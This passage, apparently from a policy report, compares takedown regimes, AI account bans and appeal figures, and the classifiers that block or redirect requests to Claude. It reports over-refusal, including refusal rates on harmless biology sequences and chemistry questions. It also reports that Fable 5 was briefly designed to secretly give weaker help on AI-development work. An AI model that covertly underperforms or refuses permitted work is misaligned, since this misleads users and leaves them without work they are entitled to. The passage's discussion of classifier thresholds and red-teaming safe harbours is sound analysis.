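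The overall rate also covers two opposite mistakes, removing posts that follow the rules and leaving up posts that break them. People can complain to the Centre about a post that a platform refused to remove, and fraud was the largest category of eligible disputes. EconoTimes' *EU Appeals Center Finds Rule Breaches in 86% of 1,000+ Scam Cases* (2026) reports that the Centre reviewed more than 1,000 cases about reported scams that had stayed online and found that 86% broke the platform's rules. Glismann (2026), in *Plattformen schludern bei Hassrede und Accountsperren*, likewise counts more than 1,700 wrong decisions without treating them all as excessive removals. People who cite the overall rate as evidence of censorship are therefore also counting scams that platforms should have taken down.

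Sullivan and colleagues think the fee structure is becoming a serious flaw. All eleven dispute bodies are free to users, and the platform pays whether it wins or loses. Without a deposit like the one in Fiala and Husovec's experiment, users with weak cases have no financial reason not to bring them, and a body earns more by hearing more disputes. The platform also has less financial incentive to make correct decisions. It can still save money by provoking fewer disputes, but winning a case doesn't reduce what it pays. Any deposit would need to be low, or users with little money at stake would not bring disputes.

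The DSA's rule on repeated false notices could matter more as platforms rely on reports. When Meta stopped searching for less severe violations and began to wait for complaints, part of its moderation became more like notice and takedown, and open to the same abuse by rivals and harassers. The DSA requires platforms to act against anyone who frequently sends clearly unfounded notices, so the victim does not have to find the sender and sue. But a platform can suspend only the senders it recognises, and the T-shirt sellers whom Google sued had used at least 65 accounts.

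## New takedown duties for intimate images and likenesses

In May 2025, the *TAKE IT DOWN Act* made it a crime to publish intimate images, including realistic AI-generated fakes, without the consent of the person shown. It also gave platforms a year to set up a notice procedure through which people can have such images removed. Congress had 27 years of experience with copyright takedowns under the DMCA to learn from, but used only part of it.

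### From request to removal

The procedure covers websites and apps that serve the public and mainly carry what users post, along with sites that regularly publish nonconsensual intimate images. Email and broadband providers are exempt. The person in the image, or someone they authorise, can send a takedown request. The request must be in writing, with a signature, contact details and enough information to find the image. It must also briefly state that the person believes in good faith that the image is "not consensual", and include any relevant information that would help the platform confirm this.

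The platform then has 48 hours to remove the image and make "reasonable efforts" to find and remove "any known identical copies". The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, enforces these duties.

| | Section 512 | Take It Down Act |
|---|---|---|
| Nature of the duty | A condition of protection from liability | A legal obligation |
| Sworn statement by the sender | Authority to act for the owner | None |
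| Deadline | "Expeditiously" | 48 hours |
| Other copies | No duty to look for them | Reasonable efforts to remove known identical copies |
| Telling the uploader | Required of hosts | Not required |
| Counter-notice | Yes | None |
| Penalty for a false notice | Damages for a knowing misrepresentation | None |
| If the platform ignores a valid notice | The owner can sue for infringement | The FTC can seek civil penalties |

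Congress evidently worked from section 512, because a removal request must contain almost the same information as a section 512 notice. It copied the steps for removing material but omitted the steps for restoring it.

The Take It Down Act's protection for good-faith removal also resembles the copyright version, but it omits an "or". Section 512 protects a host that removes material because someone claims it infringes, or because infringement is apparent. The Take It Down Act protects the removal of material that someone claims is nonconsensual "based on facts or circumstances" that make unlawful publication apparent. Read literally, the Act might not protect a platform that removes an image on a bare accusation. That could encourage platforms to review material before removing it, but only if uploaders have a realistic legal claim against the platforms.

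The duty to remove also covers some images that are not a crime to publish under the Act. Publishing an image of an adult is not a crime if the image is a matter of public concern, or if the person voluntarily exposed what it shows in a public or commercial setting. The notice procedure contains neither exception, so a platform could have to remove a picture on request even if a news outlet had posted it lawfully.

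### Speed, identity and false requests

Victims' advocates argue that the harm grows each hour an image stays online, since viewers can save it and post it elsewhere. FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson also says in an agency video that these images "can spread quickly and cause real harm". Money can't repair this harm the way it can repair a film studio's loss from a late takedown, because people who saw the image will still remember it.

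If leaving a real victim's image up for a day does 20 times as much harm as hiding a lawful image for a day, immediate removal is the better choice whenever the request has more than a 1 in 21 (about 5%) chance of being genuine. A platform should therefore act quickly even on requests it has some reason to doubt.

But this is an argument for removing an image quickly, not for keeping it down without a review. Once the image is offline, the platform could take a week to hear from the uploader without harming a real victim. The Act permits this review but doesn't require it.

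Advocates also warn against making victims identify themselves, which is a good reason not to copy the copyright counter-notice. Under the copyright rule, a former partner who had posted a picture could send a counter-notice, and the picture would return unless the victim filed a federal lawsuit. Congress could instead have required an internal complaint procedure like the EU's, in which neither side has to give the other an address. Uploaders also lost less from not having a counter-notice than the table suggests, because copyright counter-notices are rare and YouTube rejects most of them.

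Civil-liberties groups predict that people will send false requests and that platforms will grant them without review. The penalties make the second prediction plausible. The law firm Orrick, in *Nonconsensual Intimate Images Online* (2026), puts the civil penalty at $53,088 per violation. Suppose a post earned a platform $1, and the FTC won that amount for one in a hundred valid requests that the platform ignored. The platform would then profit on average from keeping the post only if the request had less than about a 1 in 530 chance of being valid. For copyright, the same assumptions and the minimum award gave a threshold of 13%. The pressure to remove posts may be weaker than this suggests, because the Act penalises only a failure to "reasonably comply", and a platform that recorded a good reason for refusing a request would have a defence.

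The number of false requests is harder to predict. The FTC wants platforms to accept requests from people without accounts, according to Data Privacy and Security Insider's *FTC's Take It Down Act Stakeholder Letter Signals a New Compliance Priority* (2026). Victims need this because they may not use the site where their picture appears. But YouTube's experience suggests that a form open to everyone attracts more abuse than one limited to known senders.

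But a request under the Act has to concern an intimate image. Anyone who opened the link could reject a request against a written news story, so backdating a copy would not help the sender as it can in a copyright claim. Requests against lawful adult material would be much harder to judge, because the reviewer would see the kind of picture the request describes without knowing who is in it or what that person agreed to. A rival or stalker could pose as an adult performer and have the performer's own work removed, and the Act gives the performer no way to object.

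Because platforms must also remove copies, one such mistake can lead to many removals, as a bad reference file does in Content ID. The National Law Review advises platforms to share hashes, short codes calculated from an image file, with StopNCII.org for adults and a similar service for minors. Other companies can then block the same picture. Victims don't have to write to every platform, but one false request can take effect on several. Because the duty to remove copies covers only identical ones, it should catch fewer parodies and news reports than Content ID, which looks for excerpts.

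The Act may also reduce the misuse of copyright notices. Some of the people who sent notices to Google Image Search in 2013 wanted photographs of themselves removed for privacy. If the photographs are intimate, people with that complaint can now use the Act's procedure instead.

### Enforcement since May 2026

The FTC (2026) began enforcing the platform duties on 19 May 2026. The week before, it had written to 15 companies, including Meta, TikTok, Reddit and X. It also opened a website for complaints. It has since sent warning letters to 12 companies that offer "nudify" tools, which turn a picture of a clothed person into a sexualised one. The FTC said these companies appeared to have no procedure for removal requests. In September it asked victims to report any platform that missed the 48-hour deadline (*How to report a platform that doesn't take down your intimate images*, 2026).

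These steps all concern images that stay up. The complaints site takes reports that a platform ignored a valid request or has no request procedure, so it will collect evidence of missed removals but little about wrongful ones. The Act does not require platforms to publish the number of requests they receive or refuse. Researchers relied on a public archive of notices to study Google Search, but they can't do so here because publishing links to the images would harm the victims again.

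Platforms should nevertheless have the records. The FTC's *Take It Down Act enforcement starts now* (2026) tells them to be ready to demonstrate compliance, and suggests giving each request a number so people can track it. A platform could use these records to publish how many requests it granted and refused, and how many images it later restored, without identifying anyone. An auditor could also check a random sample in confidence.

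According to the same guidance, the law requires platforms to "remove duplicates within 48 hours", but the statute requires only reasonable efforts to find known identical copies. A cautious platform will probably follow the regulator's stricter version, which could mean searching more widely and removing more.

### YouTube's likeness claims

On YouTube, a person or their representative can file a likeness claim against a video that contains altered or AI-generated content resembling the person's face or voice (Rijo, 2026, *YouTube adds 4 dispute categories for AI likeness claims that block videos*). The claim can block the video completely, but the uploader does not receive a strike.

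Likeness claims on YouTube don't give the claimant a share of a video's advertising revenue, so they are useless to fraudsters who want other people's royalties. They could still attract people who want to hide an embarrassing video. YouTube plans to tell uploaders both who filed a claim and whose likeness its system detected, which should make it easier to spot someone who falsely claims to represent that person.

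In August 2026 YouTube announced four categories for disputing a likeness claim. The right-hand column of the table lists the evidence each would probably need.

| Category | What the uploader asserts | Evidence needed |
|---|---|---|
| Explicit consent | The person gave permission | A release, and proof that the right person signed it |
| Parody, satire or public interest | The imitation serves comedy, criticism or news | A judgement about the video's purpose |
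| Content not altered or made with AI | The recording is authentic | The original file, or another recording of the same event |
| Claimed content doesn't appear | The video doesn't show the person | A comparison of the faces or voices |

Consent, parody and mistaken identity resemble the grounds for disputing a Content ID claim. The category for authentic recordings has no equivalent in copyright. Software could correctly recognise a politician in a real video of an angry outburst, and the politician could then claim that the video was fake. The person who filmed it might have only the file on their phone to prove that it was real.

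Rijo points out that YouTube did not announce how long reviews would take, whether people would handle all of them, or how many disputes currently succeed. If YouTube published the results by category, outsiders could distinguish face-matching errors from disagreements about satire. Content ID's single dispute rate combines the two kinds of error.

### The NO FAKES bill

A bill in Congress, the *NO FAKES Act of 2026* (U.S. Congress, 2026), would give people a federal right to control the use of "digital replicas", highly realistic computer-generated versions of their voice or appearance. The Senate Judiciary Committee approved the bill unanimously in June, according to McDermott's *Senate Judiciary Moves NO FAKES Act One Step Closer to Passage* (2026). On 30 September, Senator Ted Cruz blocked Senator Marsha Blackburn's attempt to pass her bill on deepfake lawsuits, according to Raw Story's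 *Ted Cruz torpedoes fellow Republican's signature bill on the Senate floor* (2026).

Earlier drafts of the NO FAKES Act gave uploaders no formal way to contest a removal. After open-internet groups objected, the sponsors added a counter-notice modelled on the DMCA's, according to Manatt's *Congress Reintroduces the NO FAKES Act*. Platforms would also have to tell uploaders about removals, so the bill draws more on experience with copyright takedowns than the Take It Down Act does.

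The sender of a notice would have to identify the person and the material, and declare a good-faith belief that the replica is unauthorised. The sender would also have to declare that none of the bill's exceptions applies, such as those for news reporting, parody, satire and brief or negligible uses. The platform would have to remove the material as soon as feasible, and sites for user uploads would also have to remove later copies that matched the material's digital fingerprint.

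The sender of a false notice would owe at least $25,000, or more if the victim's losses and legal fees exceeded that. This would help people like Stephanie Lenz, who lost no income when her video was taken down. The bill would also close a gap in section 512(f) by treating a failure to consider the exceptions in good faith as a knowing misrepresentation. A sender who considered them carelessly but sincerely would probably still escape liability, as the station in the Massachusetts case did.

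The penalty would deter people from sending false notices only if their victims could find them. In the T-shirt case, a false notice might have earned the attackers about $7 under the assumptions used earlier. A $25,000 penalty would make such notices unprofitable on average if the attackers had to pay it for more than one in about 3,600.

Uploaders would find it much harder to stay anonymous. A sender could sign a notice electronically, but a counter-notice would need a physical signature witnessed in person by a notary. The Free Speech Coalition's *NO FAKES Act of 2026* points out that this is stricter than the DMCA's requirement. The uploader would also have to explain under penalty of perjury why the removal was wrong, and would face the same $25,000 penalty for a misrepresentation. A right holder could get a subpoena from a court clerk to identify an uploader, but the bill gives the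 victim of a false notice no similar way to identify the sender.

After a valid counter-notice, the platform would restore the material only if it "opts to", and not before 14 days had passed. A platform could ignore every counter-notice it received and keep its safe harbour, although Senator Blackburn's office presents the counter-notice as a protection for free speech. Trendacosta (2026), in *Tell Congress*, calls the bill "another layer of internet censorship", and Inserra (2026), in *NO FAKES, Real Censorship*, warns that it could suppress AI speech. These critics have a strong argument, because restoration is optional and a platform would have little to gain by restoring a stranger's parody.

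The bill does reduce one risk of leaving material up. A platform that had tried in good faith to comply would normally owe at least $25,000 per work if it lost its safe harbour and a court found it liable. It would owe only actual damages if it had reasonably believed that the material was not a digital replica. This would protect a platform that kept a video online because it reasonably thought the video was real, but not one that recognised an AI imitation and mistakenly judged it to be satire.

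## Account bans by AI companies

The takedown duties for intimate images and likenesses apply to published material. AI companies also police what people ask their models to do, most of which nobody else sees. A company can block single requests or close the user's account. A user whose account is closed loses a tool they may need for work, under rules that the company wrote and will interpret on appeal.

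The best public evidence on these bans comes from Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. It reports how many accounts it bans, how many users appeal and how many appeals succeed.

### From detection to appeal

Anthropic looks for violations using versions of Claude instructed or trained to recognise particular kinds of misuse. Several of these classifiers can monitor the same conversation at once, according to Anthropic's *EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report* (2026). The company also compares uploaded images with databases of known child abuse material, much as Content ID compares videos with reference files.

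Anthropic warns users whose prompts appear to break its usage policy. For businesses that connect their own software to Claude, warnings depend on how much violating activity Anthropic detects across the whole account. Anthropic's help page lists three reasons for a ban: repeated violations of the usage policy, creating an account from an unsupported location, and breaking the terms of service. A ban for location does not depend on what the user asked. Someone in Russia, an unsupported location, would be breaking the rules even if they only used Claude to check their spelling.

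A user banned by Anthropic can still log in to reach an appeal form, which goes to the company's own Safeguards team. They can also delete the account and export their data, although Anthropic restricts the export after some violations. If Anthropic puts an organisation on hold because of unusual activity, members whose accounts are in good standing can ask for a review.

A ban notice may explain very little. According to Meduza's *Claude users say their accounts were banned after verification* (2026), a user in Georgia published a notice that cited "a large number of signals" of usage policy violations and said staff had confirmed the finding. The notice did not identify a rule or a conversation. An uploader who receives a Content ID claim at least knows which work they are accused of using, whereas this user could only deny having done anything wrong.

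OpenAI's *Transparency & content moderation* (2026) describes a similar procedure, which combines classifiers, reasoning models, image matching and blocklists with staff review. Penalties range from warnings and limits on sharing to termination, and OpenAI considers the severity of a violation and any earlier ones. Users can contest a warning through a link in the notification email or OpenAI's appeal form.

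Google has suspended users for using outside software to access its models. In *Appeal for Account Suspension / Request for Account Restoration*, a post on Google's developer forum, a user says Google restricted their account for sending requests through unauthorised third-party applications. In *Unresolved outlier after early-March appeals*, another user had logged in to an outside coding program with an account for Antigravity, Google's coding tool. Google banned them the next day. They appealed and promised not to do it again, but were still banned more than 17 days later.

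Google may have applied its terms correctly in both cases. But both users say they did not know about the rule, and the second points out that Google's system had accepted the login. If these accounts are accurate, a warning would probably have been enough.

### Anthropic's figures

The table combines the first figures, from Anthropic (2025), with the company's updates of August 2025, January 2026 and July 2026. The percentages are calculated from Anthropic's rounded counts.

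| Period | Bans | Appeals | Bans overturned on appeal | Share of bans appealed | Overturn rate | Share of bans overturned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| July–December 2024 | 1.1 million | 36,000 | 1,500 | 3.3% | 4.2% | 0.14% |
| January–June 2025 | 690,000 | 35,000 | 1,000 | 5.1% | 2.9% | 0.14% |
| July–December 2025 | 1.45 million | 52,000 | 1,700 | 3.6% | 3.3% | 0.12% |
| January–June 2026 | 11.4 million | 398,000 | 42,000 | 3.5% | 10.6% | 0.37% |

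Bans rose nearly eightfold in the first half of 2026, and Anthropic's report does not explain why. A change in what Anthropic counts is unlikely to be the main reason. The two reports from 2025 mention only usage policy violations as grounds for action. Later reports add the terms of service and the rules on supported regions, but that wording first appeared with the figures for late 2025, when there were only 1.45 million bans.

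Child abuse material also cannot account for much of the increase. Anthropic made 15,079 reports to the US clearing house for such material in the first half of 2026. Even if every report led to a separate ban, those bans would make up only about 0.13% of the total.

Anthropic also publishes reports on criminals and other attackers it has stopped, but its *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes these cases as notable and novel, not typical. They therefore reveal little about what the users of most of the 11.4 million accounts had done.

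In its October 2026 filing to sell shares to the US public, Anthropic estimated that customers who broke its rules had brought in 5% to 7% of its revenue in the first nine months of the year, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says Misuse Enforcement May Weigh on Revenue Growth* (2026). Anthropic also said in the filing that it expanded its detection and enforcement systems in August and September. That was too late to explain the increase in the first half of the year, but it could raise the next figure.

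Successful appeals rose about 25-fold, even faster than bans, so the share of bans that Anthropic reversed roughly tripled. The new enforcement may have caught more innocent users, but the increase could also come from more lenient reviewers or from one large mistake that produced thousands of easy appeals. Anthropic does not say whether the overturned bans all date from the same six months, so some may be older.

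### Why so few appeals succeed

Uploaders won 67% of Content ID disputes in 2025, while banned Claude users never won more than 11% of their appeals in any period. Yet Anthropic reversed 0.37% of its bans in the first half of 2026, almost the same as the 0.35% of Content ID claims reversed through disputes. The overall rates are similar because banned users appealed about seven times as often as uploaders disputed claims, but won about a sixth as often.

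Part of the reason may be that a ban takes away the whole account, so even someone with a weak case has good reason to fill in an appeal form. A Content ID claim usually isn't worth disputing without a strong case. More appeals from people with weak cases would lower the overturn rate even if Anthropic reviewed every appeal correctly.

A Content ID claim lapses if the claimant ignores the dispute for 30 days, but a Claude account stays closed until Anthropic reopens it. If the successful disputes of 2025 included the same share of lapsed claims as Berkowitz's small experiment, uploaders would have won only about 19% of disputes without the deadline. That is much closer to Anthropic's 10.6%, though the experiment was too small for a reliable estimate. Anthropic's rate may also be temporarily low if its total includes unanswered appeals. Anthropic has warned on its help page of longer response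 times than normal.

Many banned accounts may belong to automated programs, people in unsupported countries, or repeat offenders. Anthropic warns in its share filing that some users return through replacement accounts, so one person can receive several bans. Suppose 90% of the accounts banned in early 2026 were of these kinds and none of their owners appealed. The 398,000 appeals would then have come from the other 1.14 million accounts, an appeal rate of 35%, and Anthropic would have reversed 3.7% of the bans on those accounts, compared with 0.37% of all bans.

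Some people in unsupported countries probably appeal, which would help explain the low overturn rate. A user in Moscow who has done nothing harmful may feel unfairly treated, but Anthropic would be correct under its own rules to reject the appeal.

An explanation more critical of Anthropic is that it reviews its own decisions. This may well explain part of the gap, but not all of it, because Content ID claimants also judge disputes over their own claims. Social platforms decide their own appeals too, and the European Commission says they have reversed 30% of 165 million decisions appealed under the EU's DSA. Many of those decisions concerned single posts, which a reviewer can often judge in seconds, while a ban may rest on weeks of private conversations or on signals about a user's location.

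### What the overturn rate leaves out

*离谱，Claude半年封杀1140万账号！申诉后仅4.2万翻案* (2026), an article from the Chinese technology outlet 新智元, reports that 11.4 million Claude accounts were banned in half a year and only 42,000 bans were overturned on appeal. It argues that appeals are almost useless and that Anthropic would sooner ban ten thousand innocent users than miss one offender. The figures neither support that conclusion nor show that the bans were accurate, because the overturn rate would be zero both if Anthropic made no mistakes and if it rejected every appeal unread.

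If 1% of the 11.4 million bans were wrong, the 42,000 reversals corrected at most 37% of the 114,000 mistakes. If 10% were wrong, they corrected at most 3.7%. Anthropic's published figures are consistent with both error rates. Like the 67% for Content ID, the overturn rate covers only people who objected, and it depends on who judged their cases.

Anthropic could estimate what share of its bans are wrong as Meta does, by having people re-examine a random sample. The reviewers would need to work independently of the original decision and look at the conversations or other evidence behind it. Publishing the result would reveal nothing about individual users. For outsiders to calculate a false positive rate, Anthropic would also have to disclose how many legitimate accounts it has.

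OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* counts government requests for user data and reports of child abuse, with 126,597 of the latter in the first half of 2026. Neither count shows how many accounts OpenAI bans or how often it reverses a ban. OpenAI also publishes reports on its moderation and the complaints it receives, as the DSA requires, but these cover only its services in the EU. The forum posts about Google describe individual suspensions and don't show how many there are in total.

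A company has a financial reason to reverse wrongful bans of paying customers. If reviewing an appeal costs $5 and 10.6% of appeals succeed, the company spends about $47 for each account it restores. A customer who pays $20 a month would cover that in less than three months, but a free user never would. A host that wrongly removes one video usually risks losing far less money.

### Mistaken and disputed bans

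One of the clearest mistakes happened on 5 June 2026, when OpenAI, by its own admission, wrongly suspended the accounts of users who had done nothing wrong. Pingoru's *Some users may experience issues accessing OpenAI accounts* (2026) reproduces the company's status updates. OpenAI declared its services fully recovered in under three hours, but later found more affected users. It closed the incident after nearly 17 hours without saying how many accounts were affected or what caused the error.

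One user who received a ban email that day appealed and got an automated rejection. In *Account Deactivated*, a thread on OpenAI's forum, a support employee acknowledged that a known issue had wrongly deactivated some accounts and asked the user to open a support ticket, which the user had already done. Only the date links this ban to the error, but if the error did cause it, the appeal procedure upheld the kind of ban that OpenAI had publicly called a mistake.

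An overturn rate can miss errors in such an incident. OpenAI restored many of these accounts on its own initiative, so a count of successful appeals would leave them out.

Anthropic's best-documented mistake came in April 2026, when it banned more than 60 accounts belonging to one company, Belo. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic nuked a company's access to Claude* reports that Anthropic later restored the service, and that the only apparent explanation was a false positive, probably from an automated system. Belo could appeal only through a Google form. Many other users replied to its public complaint that they had been filling in the same form for months without success. Publicity may have helped Belo, as it helped the Instagram users whose cases the BBC took up, but the reports don't prove that it did.

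In *Anthropic bans orgs without warning*, alpinisme, an employee of an agricultural technology company, described a similar ban on about 70 users. The emails looked like notices to individuals, so alpinisme first searched their own recent activity for a possible cause. Colleagues then compared messages and realised that Anthropic had banned everyone without warning, including the account administrators. More than a day later, they were still waiting for an answer. This is one person's account and does not establish that the ban was wrong. But even a correct finding against one employee could do a lot of damage if it closes 70 accounts, and the administrators could not fix a problem they had never heard about.

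Other disputed bans followed identity checks. In October 2026 Claude users reported losing their accounts immediately after uploading a Russian passport. One was a Russian citizen living on a four-year visa in New Zealand, a country Anthropic supports. Anthropic had charged him for his subscription two days earlier. Users with Russian documents in Georgia and Armenia described similar problems. Some people with Chinese passports passed the check, although Anthropic supports neither China nor Russia. Anthropic had not commented when Meduza published its report.

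The company's published rules restricted locations and did not mention nationality. If it banned the man in New Zealand for his passport alone, it either made a mistake or applied a rule it had not published. Another signal may have triggered the ban instead, such as an earlier connection from Russia. The notices users published are too vague to show which happened. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Makes Location and Ownership Key to Claude Access* (2026), the updated policy that took effect on 12 November bases individuals' access on where they live and excludes overseas companies controlled from unsupported areas.

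An outside reviewer could settle some of these cases, but European law may not provide one. Anthropic considers only some features of Claude.ai to be covered by the DSA, so it isn't clear whether a user banned over a private conversation could take the case to an independent dispute body. Search Engine Journal reports that the European Commission has placed ChatGPT's search feature, which has about 159 million monthly users in the EU, under the DSA's stricter duties for the largest services. This designation doesn't cover everything people do with ChatGPT.

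A dispute body with jurisdiction still needs to see the evidence. Appeals Centre's *Transparency Report* (2026) states that in the vast majority of account suspension cases, platforms do not provide the content the Centre needs for an independent review. The evidence against an AI user may be even harder to share, since it can include private conversations and details of how the company detects misuse. The user could consent to releasing the conversations, but the company would still have to explain the other signals it used.

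### A safe harbour for safety researchers

Some people deliberately break usage policies to test a model's safety. To find out whether a model will help write malicious software, a researcher has to ask it to. A classifier that flags the request has correctly identified its content, as Content ID does when it finds a song in a parody, but it can't reliably determine why the person asked.

Longpre, Kapoor, Klyman and colleagues (2024) proposed protection for this work in *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming*. Red teaming means attacking a system to find its weaknesses. They asked AI companies for two commitments. Under a legal safe harbour, a company would promise not to sue researchers who act in good faith and follow its rules for disclosing flaws. Under a technical safe harbour, it would also protect those researchers' accounts from suspension. The second commitment matters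 because a company can stop a study without going to court, by closing the researcher's account. Hundreds of people signed an open letter supporting the proposal.

Criminals can call themselves researchers, so a company can't exempt everyone who claims to be one. Longpre and colleagues suggested letting independent organisations, such as universities, decide who gets protected access, and giving suspended researchers a transparent appeals process. Advance vetting would keep out more impostors, but it could exclude capable people who do not work for a recognised institution. They could appeal a suspension, but their work would stop while they waited.

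Companies have adopted parts of the proposal. OpenAI extended its legal protection to academic research on model safety after seeing a draft. In August 2024 Anthropic began paying selected researchers to look for ways around its safeguards, and OpenAI later ran a similar programme for biological risks. Participants can attack the company's chosen targets without fear of a ban. These programmes do not protect researchers who want to study something else, such as whether a model gives worse advice to poor people, or who do not want the company to know about a critical study in advance.

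Researchers also asked for an exemption from section 1201 of the DMCA, which prohibits bypassing technical locks on copyrighted works. The Copyright Office declined to recommend one in October 2024, concluding that the researchers' difficulties came from the companies' control over their own services, so an exemption would not solve them. That reasoning is sound for account bans, because permission to bypass a lock does not oblige a company to keep anyone as a customer.

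In January 2026 HackerOne, which runs programmes that reward people for reporting security flaws, published a standard safe harbour for AI research. Companies that adopt it agree to treat good-faith testing as authorised and to waive terms of service that would prohibit it. The waiver removes the justification for a ban, but automated enforcement could still close an account before anyone realised it belonged to a researcher. A company could reduce that risk by marking approved accounts and requiring a person to contact the researcher before any suspension.

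## Classifiers that block or redirect requests to AI models

An AI company can also block a single request, or send it to a weaker model, and leave the user's account open. A block harms the user much less than a ban, but it can happen to anyone who asks about chemistry or computer security. Companies have to make these decisions within seconds, so they automate them with classifiers.

### From a score to a block

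Anthropic has published more about its classifiers than most companies have about theirs. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes the first version, which Anthropic built to stop Claude from helping people make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. The "constitution" is a list of permitted and prohibited kinds of content. For example, it permits explaining high-school chemistry but not how to purify restricted chemicals. Anthropic trains the classifiers on examples of each kind generated by a language model.

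One classifier reads the user's request. Another reads Claude's answer as Claude produces it. After each word or part of a word, this second classifier estimates the probability that the full answer will be harmful. If that probability passes a threshold, the answer stops. A lower threshold is stricter, as in social media moderation.

Harmful and harmless requests can get the same classifier score, because the same question about growing a virus can come from someone developing a vaccine or someone planning an attack. Anthropic therefore can't set a threshold that separates them without mistakes, and a stricter threshold stops more lawful work along with more misuse.

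Sharma and colleagues first decided how many wrongful refusals they would accept, then chose the thresholds that stopped the most attacks within those limits. One limit allowed refusals to rise by at most half a percentage point on a public collection of longer chatbot conversations. A published false positive rate therefore depends on both how good the classifier is and how many wrongful refusals the company was willing to accept.

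### Anthropic's published rates

The table lists Anthropic's main figures. They count different things, so they do not form a single trend.

| System | What it was tested on | Result |
|---|---|---|
| First prototype (paper of January 2025) | Claude.ai traffic | About 44% refused |
| Improved version (same paper) | Claude.ai traffic | False positive rate of about 1.74% |
| Chemical weapons version (same paper) | 5,000 Claude.ai conversations | Refusals up by 0.38 percentage points |
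| Chemical weapons version (same paper) | Chemistry questions from two science tests | False positive rates of 26.05% and 1.50% |
| Constitutional Classifiers++ (December 2025) | Queries to Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.05% flagged |
| Claude Fable 5 safeguards (June 2026) | User sessions | Triggered in under 5% |

Sharma and colleagues had tuned the prototype to resist attacks, and it would have been unusable as a product. The chemical weapons version was far less intrusive. It raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points, or about 19 extra refusals in 5,000 conversations, an increase Anthropic says was not statistically significant.

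Someone who uses Claude for advanced chemistry would probably get refusals far more often than the average suggests. The 26.05% rate comes from GPQA, a set of very difficult science questions, and the 1.50% rate comes from MMLU, a broader and easier exam.

Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, added a first check that uses little compute and is based on Claude's internal activity while it writes an answer. In a month of background testing on real traffic, this check sent about 5.5% of the traffic to a stronger classifier. The system combined the two scores and flagged 0.05% of all queries, or roughly one in 110 of those the first check sent on. The first check can be oversensitive because it doesn't block anything by itself.

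Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* presents the 0.05% refusal rate as an 87% drop from the original 0.38%. This overstates the improvement, because the older figure is an increase in refused conversations and the newer one is a share of individual queries. When Cunningham and colleagues compared their systems side by side, the older design refused 0.073% of production traffic, so the drop was closer to a third. Two intermediate designs refused even less, 0.038% and 0.036%, but attackers found serious weaknesses in them more often.

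Anthropic's summary also calls the 0.05% a refusal rate "on harmless queries", but the paper counts every flagged query, harmful or not. The false positive rate is therefore at most 0.05%, but this figure does not measure the share of blocks that were wrong.

Neither OpenAI nor Google appears to have published a comparable rate, but OpenAI acknowledges in its *Life Science Research Special Access Program* that its standard safeguards can cause "high friction for some researchers".

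### Redirection on Claude Fable 5

When Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, it added classifiers for cybersecurity, for biology and chemistry, and for attempts to copy the model's abilities into a competing one. A request that triggers any of them goes to a weaker model, at first Claude Opus 4.8, and the user sees a notice. Redirecting the request is much better than refusing it if the weaker model can do the job.

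The "under 5%" figure is a share of sessions, which can contain many requests. If each session had 20 requests and each request had an independent 0.26% chance of triggering the safeguards, about 5% of sessions would be affected. At the earlier system's 0.05% rate, about 1% of sessions would be. The figure also includes requests that Anthropic meant to redirect, so it isn't a false positive rate.

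When Fable 5 launched, Anthropic deliberately redirected almost all biology questions. Understanding AI's *Anthropic's Fable is the most locked-down public model we've ever seen* reports that even "What is protein?" was redirected, though Fable 5 soon answered it normally. In August, Anthropic retrained the classifier with more detailed rules on harmless uses. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) says this cut biology-related redirections by about 85% in the company's tests.

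A month later, Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* reported that users of the company's coding tool could expect about 60% fewer cybersecurity interventions per session than with Fable 5. Some of this reduction came from a rule change that let the model search for software vulnerabilities. Neither percentage comes with a starting rate, so the 85% cut could leave biologists with one redirection in a thousand requests or one in ten.

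Text the user did not write can also trigger Fable's safeguards. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable models* explains that the classifiers check files, search results and anything else the model reads. Anthropic tells people doing routine security work to "expect high fallback rates". To discourage coordinated attacks, it charges for requests that its biology, copying and AI-development classifiers stop before any answer appears. It says its false positive rates are lowest in these areas, but doesn't give the rates. If a weaker model then answers, Anthropic bills that answer separately, with a credit for part of the extra cost.

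Businesses that connect their own software to Claude have to set up the redirection themselves, according to Anthropic's guide. Until they do, a blocked request gets no answer from the weaker model, and a mistaken block that would slow down a person in a chat window could stop an automated process.

Anthropic's first safeguard for AI development was more troubling. Fable 5 was designed to give less effective help with some work on advanced language models without telling the user. Anthropic dropped the secrecy a day after launch, following a backlash from researchers and developers, according to Fortune (2026). Willison, in *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude*, quotes the company's apology for making "the wrong tradeoff". Such requests now go to a weaker model, and users can see this. A hidden limit is worse than an open block because the user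 may rely on a poor answer and has no reason to report a mistake.

### Outside evidence on wrongful refusals

*BioFirewall* (2026) describes a test of how three Claude models handled 844 biological sequences, some of which coded for toxins. Claude Sonnet 5 refused to engage with 82.8% of the toxins and 37.6% of the harmless sequences. Claude Opus 4.8 refused 76.4% of the toxins but only 6.6% of the harmless ones. Claude Haiku 4.5, a smaller model, refused essentially nothing.

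Opus 4.8 refused nearly as many toxins as Sonnet 5, with less than a fifth of the wrongful refusals. A lower threshold alone can't explain that gap, so Opus 4.8 must have been much better at telling which requests to refuse. This is encouraging for biologists, because better systems can reduce wrongful refusals without giving up much protection.

The test still doesn't show how often working scientists are refused, because the sequences researchers chose for it differ from a normal day's requests. Refusing a request about a toxin is also not always right, since a company that screens DNA orders for dangerous sequences has to examine those sequences.

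The safeguards make outside testing harder. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports that several independent organisations could not fully evaluate Fable 5 after its launch because it refused some of their test prompts or sent them to Opus 4.8. The organisations could still have counted the refusals, but they could not have measured how well Fable 5 would have handled those prompts.

### Why most blocks can be wrong

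As with copyright filters, most of the blocks made by even an excellent classifier will be wrong if the misuse it looks for is rare enough. Suppose that 100 of 1,000,000 requests are harmful, and that a classifier catches 95 of them but also blocks 0.1% of the other 999,900. It makes about 1,095 blocks, of which about 1,000, or 91%, are wrong. The table compares this with a looser and a stricter threshold, again with assumed numbers.

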